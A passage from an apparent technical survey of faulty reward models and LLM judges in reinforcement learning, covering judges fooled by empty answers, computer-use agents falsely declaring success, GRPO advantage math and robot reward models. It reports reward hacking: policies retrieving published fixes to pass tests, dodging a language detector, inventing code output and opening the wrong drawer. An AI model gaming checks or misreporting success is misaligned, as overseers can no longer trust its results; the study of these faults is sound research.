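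Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, as answers to five sets of questions. Every acceptance was a false positive. They also measured how closely the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set | Agreement with people (κ) |
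| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than the smaller Qwen model, but it accepted empty responses five times as often. The agreement test could not detect this because it included only ordinary attempts at the questions. Held-out accuracy, discussed in an earlier section, has the same weakness. The general-purpose judges all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be less likely to accept such simple responses.

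Among judges in the Qwen2.5 family, false-positive rates were low at 7 and 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt gave this idea some support. It cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero, though only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended questions. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate to 51% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 13% to 40%.

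Zhao and colleagues made the retrained judge by training Qwen2.5-7B on a public set of 160,000 labelled responses, plus 20,000 solutions that they cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. None of the truncated solutions matched any of the ten test responses. An existing judge trained on the 160,000 responses alone had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training in checking answers. The truncated solutions mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. But the test used a fixed list of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new ones.

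### Swapping the prompt

A preference model has no reference answer, so only the prompt defines a good response. If the model gives a polished response a high score whatever the prompt, it is rewarding polish. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures this by keeping the response and changing the prompt, much like the altered-instruction tests of robot reward models in an earlier section. It rescores each response under a generic instruction such as "Please respond.", under three paraphrases of the original prompt, and under wrong prompts, some random and others similar to the original in topic or length. If the score depends on the request, it should fall under a wrong prompt and barely change under a paraphrase.

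Another measure is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. This share is A/(A + E), where A is the variance of the prompts' average scores and E is the variance of scores around the average for each prompt. On HelpSteer, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, this share was 0.26 for the human ratings and 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 reward models and judges.

Much of this clustering remained when the generic instruction replaced every prompt, so it must come partly from the responses themselves, perhaps from their subject, length or style. The correlation across prompts between average model score and average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, but only between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. The models therefore used the prompt, but a large part of their scores did not depend on it. The generic instruction is also an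 unusual input, so it may affect the scores in other ways.

A large between-prompt share is harmless in best-of-n selection but matters when developers filter a whole dataset by score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the highest-scoring 30% of the HelpSteer responses, then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The second selection was less helpful for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Differences in score between prompts therefore carry some information about quality. Of nine models compared, the one that penalised wrong prompts most did not select the most helpful responses, so sensitivity to the prompt does not guarantee good selection.

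### False success on a computer

Sun and colleagues use the term "false success" for a session in which a computer-using agent declares a task complete when it has failed. To measure how often judges accept such sessions, they recorded 1,019 agent sessions on websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each session, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. An answer that the agent had not obtained or checked through the computer counted as a failure even if it was right. By these labels, 57% of the sessions failed.

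The 27 judges saw the instruction, the text of every step and the last five screenshots. The table gives the share of successes and the share of failures that some of the judges accepted. The hard set contains 284 of the sessions, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on, and 70% of the set are failures.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures accepted |
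| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 12% | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99% | 40% | 98% | 86% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (Qwen3.5-9B retrained) | 87% | 14% | 66% | 42% |

Together, the judges wrongly accepted three times as many sessions as they wrongly rejected. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted successes and failures at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts carried almost no information about the outcome. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, fell from 89.7% accuracy on the full set to 69.7% on the hard set, where always answering "fail" would have been equally accurate.

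Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the agent's own text. When they removed the record of actions and reasoning, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Accuracy changed little when they varied which screenshots the judge saw or how many, from one to sixteen. These results show that judges depend on the text, but they are weaker evidence that the text causes false successes. Because accuracy fell without it, the text helps judges more than it misleads them. A direct test would change only the agent's closing claim.

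Another explanation, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *OS-Themis*, is that many small successes in a long session can hide the one failure that decides the outcome. They compared judging methods on 1,409 sessions, about half of them successful. One method checks the screens in order and accepts the session as soon as any screen seems to meet the goal. Another looks only at the last two screens. Using Qwen3-VL-235B, both methods recognised about 70% of the successful sessions, but only 67% of the sessions accepted by the first method were real successes, compared with 86% for the second.

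A judge that checks every screen can make a mistake on any of them. If each screen in a failed session had an independent 2% chance of looking like success, a 50-screen failure would pass 64% of the time. Li and colleagues instead split the session into milestones, check each one from the screens before and after it, and have a reviewing model look for missing milestones. Averaged over eight models, 91% of the sessions this method accepted were successes, and it accepted 70% of all successes. The last-two-screens method averaged 86% and 57%.

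Sun and colleagues had strong models judge a large pool of sessions, then retrained a 9-billion-parameter judge on about 97,000 samples from the sessions with near-unanimous verdicts. After this fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning that concentrated on the remaining false successes. The retrained judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, accepts far fewer failures than before. On the hard set, its acceptance rate fell by 43 percentage points for failures but also by 31 points for successes, so much of the change is greater strictness. The training labels can still contain errors that all the strong models share, because requiring agreement removes only disputed labels.

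Cost is a reason to accept a weaker judge. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

### Making the judge look for evidence

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) changes how the judge gathers evidence. Its Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It then scores the agent's work against the rubric twice, first from the action record and then with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots do not support. Another pass looks for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

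The verifier gives a process score and an outcome verdict. The process score is the share of rubric points the agent earned, without penalties for obstacles beyond its control. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login wall can get a perfect process score and still fail the outcome verdict.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two earlier ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on web sessions run by a small agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 sessions and outside annotators labelled 106. Each cell gives the in-house result first.

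| Verifier and model | False positives | Successes missed | Agreement with people (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 0.31, 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% | 0.43, 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 0.44, 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 0.33, 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 0.64, 0.58 |

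The newer model, GPT-5.2, accounts for much of the drop in false positives on the in-house sessions. But running the older verifiers on GPT-5.2 also made them miss more successes, while the new design improved overall agreement. The outside set is the fairer test because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier by repeatedly checking it against the in-house labels.

Even an 8% false-positive rate can be a problem when the agent usually fails. The results imply that about 17% of the outside sessions succeeded. Out of 100 such sessions, the Universal Verifier would accept about 12 successes and 7 failures, so more than a third of the sessions it accepted would be failures. The original WebVoyager would accept about 15 successes and 50 failures.

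People also find these sessions difficult to judge. The outside annotators agreed with one another at a κ of only 0.53 to 0.57, so matching human agreement is a modest standard. When they saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have helped them notice errors they had missed, or it may simply have swayed them.

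### Reading code and running it

For software, developers can run the program. A unit test is a short piece of code that checks whether the program behaves as expected, and coding agents often earn their reward by passing a set of these. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained judges to predict the test result from the record of the agent's work, without running anything. The judge answers "yes" or "no", and its score comes from the log-probabilities of the two answers:

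score = exp(ℓ_yes) / [exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no)]

Developers often choose a language-model judge by its best-of-n results. Shum and colleagues found two judges that raised best-of-n success by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, while the second made training collapse.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task and four of them work. One judge gives 0.9 to every working attempt and 0.1 to every failure. Another gives 0.95 to one working attempt, 0.2 to each of the other three and 0.8 to every failure. Best-of-eight selection would pick a working attempt with either judge. But reinforcement learning uses all eight scores, so training on the second judge's scores would discourage three working attempts and reinforce all four failures.

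Shum and colleagues therefore add two measurements. The first is AUROC, the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, which was 0.095 higher for the judge that trained well. The second is calibration error, which measures how far a judge's scores are from actual success rates. If 100 attempts score 0.9 and only 60 succeed, the gap for that group is 0.3, and calibration error is the average gap over all groups. The judge that trained well had about a third of the other judge's calibration error.

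The second judge was worse at both calibration and ranking, so the collapsed run cannot show which defect caused the collapse. Calibration may matter less than ranking when training compares attempts at the same task, as it did here. Adding 0.2 to every score for one task would worsen calibration but leave those comparisons unchanged. Calibration matters more if the score is added to a test result, because the size of the score then affects its weight relative to the test result.

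The policy scored 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, when a good judge was the only reward, about the same as the 30.0% it scored with tests alone. It scored 15.0% with a judge that had similar best-of-n gains but lower AUROC and poor calibration. Progress with the good judge was faster at first and weaker later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to inaccurate scores. Combining the judge with tests worked best, and a later section covers such combinations.

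### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests only approximate what the user wants, and a judge trained on test results can learn the tests' mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests that check something unrelated to the written request, and others that require the program to reproduce a typing error. A correct solution can fail such tests. When the team sorted tasks by how often a policy solved them, badly specified tasks were far more common in the never-solved group. A low pass rate may therefore be due to a bad test rather than a hard problem.

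A policy can also pass good tests by finding the published fix online instead of solving the problem, because the tests examine only the finished code. In one set of training attempts, 4.3% retrieved an existing solution, and these passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The Qwen Team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises suspicious ways of getting information. A reviewing model looks for new shortcuts during training so that the team can update the monitor. The table shows results averaged over three sets of programming tasks.

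| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the policy trained without the monitor. But the same monitor influenced training and classified the results, so any shortcut it cannot detect counts as a clean pass.

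Tests are less useful for web pages, because appearance and interaction also matter. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a policy against judges that were given the source code and fixed screenshots. The policy learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. A third judge uses a browser to click, scroll and fill in forms on the page, then grades the code and recordings of the interaction. The policy trained with this judge reached higher test scores without the growth in length. The judge plans all its actions before the browser carries them out, so it can still miss faults outside the planned path.

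## How an insensitive reward stalls learning

On the hardest computer sessions in the previous section, one judge accepted 99% of the successes and 99% of the failures. A policy trained on such verdicts learns almost nothing about the task. Whether and how it still changes depends on the small remaining differences between scores and on how the training algorithm treats them.

### Eight rollouts, one update

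Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares their scores. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, give the formula for a rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The policy's parameters θ then change by

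Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where G is the number of rollouts, η is the learning rate and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes rollout i more likely. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a robot policy makes eight attempts to put a cup on a plate, and two succeed. The table gives the advantages under four sets of invented scores, with ε small enough to ignore.

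| Rollout | Successes 0.95, failures 0.05 | All 0.95 | 0.951 or 0.950 at random | 0.951 for stopping above the plate, otherwise 0.950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Success | +1.73 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 2. Success | +1.73 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 3. Drops the cup | −0.58 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 4. Drops the cup | −0.58 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 5. Misses the cup | −0.58 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 6. Misses the cup | −0.58 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
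| 7. Stops above the plate | −0.58 | 0 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 8. Stops above the plate | −0.58 | 0 | −1 | +1.73 |

When all eight scores are 0.95, every advantage is zero, so only a KL penalty, if there is one, can still move the policy. Such ties also occur with a perfect reward when all attempts succeed or all fail. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes random score differences of 0.001 produce an update on the same scale as a real difference of 0.9. The standard deviation here is 0.0005, so scores 0.0005 above or below the mean get advantages of 1 or −1. Whatever the size of the score differences, the squared advantages in a group add up to the number of rollouts, unless all the scores are equal. In this group, the update encourages one success and three failures, and discourages the other success and the other three failures.

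Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, would make these advantages 2,000 times smaller. A larger ε also helps, shrinking them to a third of their size at ε = 0.001. DAPO's filter doesn't help because the scores aren't identical, though rounding them first would create ties (discussed in a later section).

Over many updates, random differences make the policy drift. Their effects cancel on average across runs, but not within any single run. For example, a simple random walk of 400 equal steps typically ends about 20 steps from its start.

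In the last column the differences are just as small, but the same failure always scores highest. Stopping above the plate gets exactly the advantage that success got under the useful reward, so the policy learns to stop there. Meanwhile, the average score can rise by at most 0.001, so a developer watching a plot of the reward would probably see a flat line.

### When a verdict still contains a signal

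Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does with a verifier, meaning any program or judge that accepts or rejects a rollout. Their key quantity is Youden's index:

J = share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted

An accepted rollout scores 1 and a rejected one 0, so J is also the difference between the average score of a success and that of a failure. After GRPO's division, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In a simplified model with only good and bad responses, the probability p of a bad response changes at the rate

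dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Training eliminates bad responses if J is positive and makes them dominant if J is negative. If J is zero, the share of bad responses only drifts randomly. Rad and colleagues used artificially corrupted test results to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Learning can still be very slow when J is positive but small. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of successes and 85% of failures, and a quarter of rollouts succeed. J is 0.10 and σ is 0.33, so the gap between the average advantages of successes and failures is 0.30. With perfect verdicts it would be 2.31. The individual updates are about as large as before, but only a small part of each makes success more likely.

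The model assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any kind of failure. If it accepts one kind more often than others, J describes only the current mixture of failures, and J will fall as the policy produces more of that kind.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Continuous scores raise the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. In the eight-rollout example, it is 0.15 for the useful reward and 0.00000025 for the random differences.

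Their main theorem gives a lower limit on training time. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts under the starting policy. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

This happens because the gradient of the expected score is the average of (r − mean r) · ∇ log π over the policy's responses, which is close to zero when likely responses all score close to the mean. The proof also shows that low variance in the scores makes the higher derivatives small, so the objective is flat around the starting policy and the gradient does not grow quickly once training begins.

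Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, because it depends only on their order. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly while giving nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest. These are existence results, so they don't imply that accurate models tend to make training slow. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

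The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The limit on training time holds for any network that generates text token by token in the usual way, but the comparisons between reward models hold only for a policy with a separate parameter for every response. The theory also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, scores of 0.951 for successes and 0.950 for failures would train the policy as well as scores of 0.95 and 0.05. Low variance is then a problem mainly because any noise is likely to outweigh the real differences.

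To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a compressed copy of the gold reward, which kept its rankings but reduced the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the gold reward, with all scores on a common scale.

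| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy from the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy from the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

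The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High reward variance therefore sped up learning but did not produce a better final policy.

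After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The comparison covers only a few reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but make learning slow.

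Variance can also come from things other than success. If a share p of rollouts succeeds, and successes and failures have mean scores m₁ and m₀, then

Var(r) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)² + average variance within each outcome

Only the first term reflects the outcome. A reward that scores responses by length can have high variance even when m₁ and m₀ are equal, so it would move the policy quickly without teaching the task. Razin and colleagues saw something similar with RM-Gemma-2B, a public model. It had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score didn't rise to match.

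### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. In the proof, two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to every other response. A policy that almost never produces the response that one model scores highly gets nearly constant scores from that model and learns extremely slowly, but it would learn quickly with the other model.

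Razin and colleagues found the same dependence in practice when they trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold score differed between policies, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best one for every policy. The best choice may also change during training. For example, a reward that separates reaching the cup from missing it is useful early in a robot's training, but it gives every attempt about the same score once the robot always reaches the cup.

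### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* goes further and classifies individual reward errors by their effect on training. The analysis starts from a simplified policy in which changing the probability of one response has no direct effect on any other. The logit of a response, the number that sets its probability, then grows at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − mean r]

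A common response with a modest advantage can therefore gain probability faster than a rare response with a large one. Suppose the best response scores 1 and starts with probability 0.01, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and starts at 0.30, and all others score −1. The mean is −0.44, so the growth rates are 0.014 for the best response and 0.372 for the mediocre one. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, the mean rises towards 0.8, leaving the best response with a tiny probability and a small advantage. The paper's theorem shows that learning the best response can take arbitrarily long if it is rare enough at the start.

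Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 can be beneficial because it removes the trap. The best response is then the only one above the mean, so the policy moves straight to it. For the same reason, giving a bad response a middling score can be harmful, even if the score is too low for the policy to end up favouring that response.

Other errors do little harm. A response that the reward model wrongly scores below the policy's initial average usually gains no probability anyway, so the error matters little unless that response was the best one available. Errors on very unlikely responses also have little effect, but only for a limited time. In the proof, the threshold below which a probability counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which a bad answer starts with a probability of one in a thousand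 and ends up dominating the optimal policy.

The classification suggests a better accuracy test that doesn't count a ranking mistake when the worse responses score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this test usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Knowing which errors are harmless in a simplified model is evidently not enough to choose a reward model in practice.

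Partial credit is a more practical application. The experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only when the response met both. If the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it satisfying only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the policy was equally likely to meet either constraint, both rewards worked. In some unequal cases, however, partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed. If the policy never meets both constraints, the strict reward gives every response the same score.

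### A robot judge before and after repair

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, which labelled each time step of the video 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy's reward rose during training, but its true success rate stayed at zero across five runs. The model often wrongly output 1 while the robot was still picking up the nut.

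Their fix, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins, without changing the judge's parameters. It needs three successful demonstrations per simulated task, or ten on a real robot, with a label showing when the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames. Clips that end before the task is complete serve as examples of unfinished work.

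A second vision-language model then receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that it misjudged. It proposes a new instruction, and Demo2Reward keeps the proposal if it improves

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 · share of finished clips accepted

The search runs for 100 steps and starts over ten times. The restarts matter because an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely moves away from it.

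The new instructions describe what success looks like. For the nut, the instruction mentions a grey circular object fully seated on a red peg, with no visible gap. Some descriptions are wrong, such as a "red stick" that is really blue, but they still improved the judge's verdicts. The table gives the results on the demonstration clips for four tasks, with J calculated from the two acceptance rates.

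| Task | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nut on peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0.41 |
| Pick and place a can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Square nut on peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 0.32 → 0.07 |

On the first task, the original judge accepted unfinished clips more often than finished ones. On the stick task, it rejected everything, which would leave every group of rollouts tied at zero.

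Gumbsch and colleagues then trained policies with one verdict from the judge at the end of each episode, because querying it at every step takes too much computation. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% on the four tasks from the MetaWorld simulator, where even policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60–80%. It came close to the true reward on pushing a mug under a coffee machine. Most of the other vision-language rewards they tested produced no meaningful success. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the policy trained with Demo2Reward matched one trained on a hand-written success test and did about 20% better than one trained with the original judge. The hand-written test checked only the position of the gripper, which held the lid from the start.

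On the can and the square nut, the repair lowered J because the judge rejected many more successes, yet the policies learned better than with the original judge. This suggests that accepting a few failures can harm learning more than rejecting many successes. However, the rates come from clips of three successful demonstrations, and the judge may behave differently on a learning policy's mistakes.

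### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Before language models were used as judges, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a simulated arm to reach a point while randomly flipping some of its rewards. The arm still learned when most successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as more failures were rewarded. They argued that a false positive draws the policy back to the wrong place, whereas a policy that misses the reward for one success can still find another.

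Some of this asymmetry arises because successes are rare early in training. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a 20% false-negative rate leaves four successes unrewarded, while a 20% false-positive rate rewards 196 failures.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using games that reward an agent only occasionally. Adding small rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations lowered the final score more than removing some of the correct rewards. They caution that the rewards in their tasks were extremely sparse, which may exaggerate the effect.

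False negatives can also stop learning. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) studied DreamerV3, an agent that learns from rewards predicted by its own network. If the network predicts a reward of 1 a step late, its squared error is 2, compared with 1 for predicting no reward, so the network learned to omit rare rewards. In one sequence of robot tasks, the agent completed the first task but got stuck on the second because its network didn't predict the reward for completing it. Spreading each reward over neighbouring steps helped on three sets of tasks. On a fourth, the survival game Crafter, two of the three ways of spreading rewards made the agent perform worse, probably because they produced more false positives.

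Recent work on language models separates random reward errors from errors that a policy can learn to trigger. When the errors are random, false positives lower accuracy only slightly more than false negatives do. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

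The J/σ formula may explain this. Suppose J = 0.3 and the policy succeeds 20% of the time. The gap in average advantage is 1.26 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.70 if they are all false positives. At a success rate of 90%, the gap is 0.68 with false negatives and 1.76 with false positives. False positives therefore reduce the gap more when the policy usually fails, and false negatives reduce it more when the policy usually succeeds.

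Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried a similar comparison in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but they show that their design can't settle it. They applied each error to a whole group of rollouts at once. With false-negative rate a and false-positive rate b, the group's advantages keep their direction with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), reverse with probability ab, and otherwise become zero. These probabilities stay the same if a and b are swapped.

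In the same experiments, adding random noise by reversing all the test results for 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. Using a small language model as the judge was much more damaging. The reward from the judge rose while the policy's true score fell, even though the judge accepted more than 90% of correct programs.

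In the clearest test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on long sums and added specific errors to a perfect checker. Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repeated words.

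Systematic false positives did lasting damage to training. A checker that accepted nearly correct answers could still separate right answers from most wrong ones at the start, but the policy learned to satisfy it. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every rollout earned the same reward and training stalled.

When any response containing the word "Certainly" was rewarded, accuracy plateaued at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. Rewarding the word "python" drove accuracy down to 0.6%. The policy could add "Certainly" to a correct calculation, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output. The result depended largely on how often the starting policy used the rewarded phrase and whether responses containing it tended to be right. The initial error rate predicted the result poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near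 misses on only one side of the correct answer, they halved the range of accepted errors but got a worse policy.

Using the perfect checker on one step in ten rescued most of the stalled runs. Once the faulty checker accepted everything, its updates were close to zero, so the perfect checker alone set the direction of training. Preventing the collapse under "python" required using the perfect checker on every second step.

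Both kinds of error can behave differently outside such controlled tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested false positives that occur naturally in incomplete unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Accepting some wrong programs evidently doesn't cause a collapse if the policy doesn't find a reliable way to produce them.

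False negatives can be concentrated on hard problems, where they do the most harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If only one of eight attempts at a hard problem is correct and the verifier rejects it, all eight score zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct one.

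## Testing a reward model before training on it

Developers usually check that a learned reward scores successes above failures before training on it, and that the policy's true success rate rises during training. A reward can pass both checks even if training on it makes a particular fault more common.

### A fault that grows along with success

The wrong-object failures described in the opening section are the clearest example. In *CriticHack*, a simulated robot has to open a cabinet's middle drawer at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open and doesn't complete the task.

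The researchers took a policy trained only on demonstrations and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on several rewards, using 5,040 attempts per run. They then tested every final policy from the same 512 random seeds. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes from these rates in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
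| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The simulator's reward raised the success rate, but its 1.6-point change in wrong-object failures was within the 3.6-point margin of error. The published recipe adds Robometer's progress predictions and ends an attempt once the success estimate passes 0.6. In related runs on the same task, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

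A developer who trained on Robometer and tracked the success rate would see it rise from 17% to 27%. Training on the simulator's reward worked slightly better, but developers learn a reward when they have no such reward to compare it with.

The effect was smaller with another starting policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Training on Robometer's reward raised this policy's success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training on the simulator's reward left those failures roughly unchanged. The opening section's counts of converted failures come from this policy.

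The researchers also ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per reward. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials for the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's reward. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0% respectively. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. This shows that a habit learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, but the experiment didn't test training on real camera images.

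### How a good accuracy figure hides the fault

Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts, but its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures was 0.539, barely better than chance.

AUROC is an average over success-failure pairs, so it splits exactly by type of failure:

A = λ · A_W + (1 − λ) · A_N

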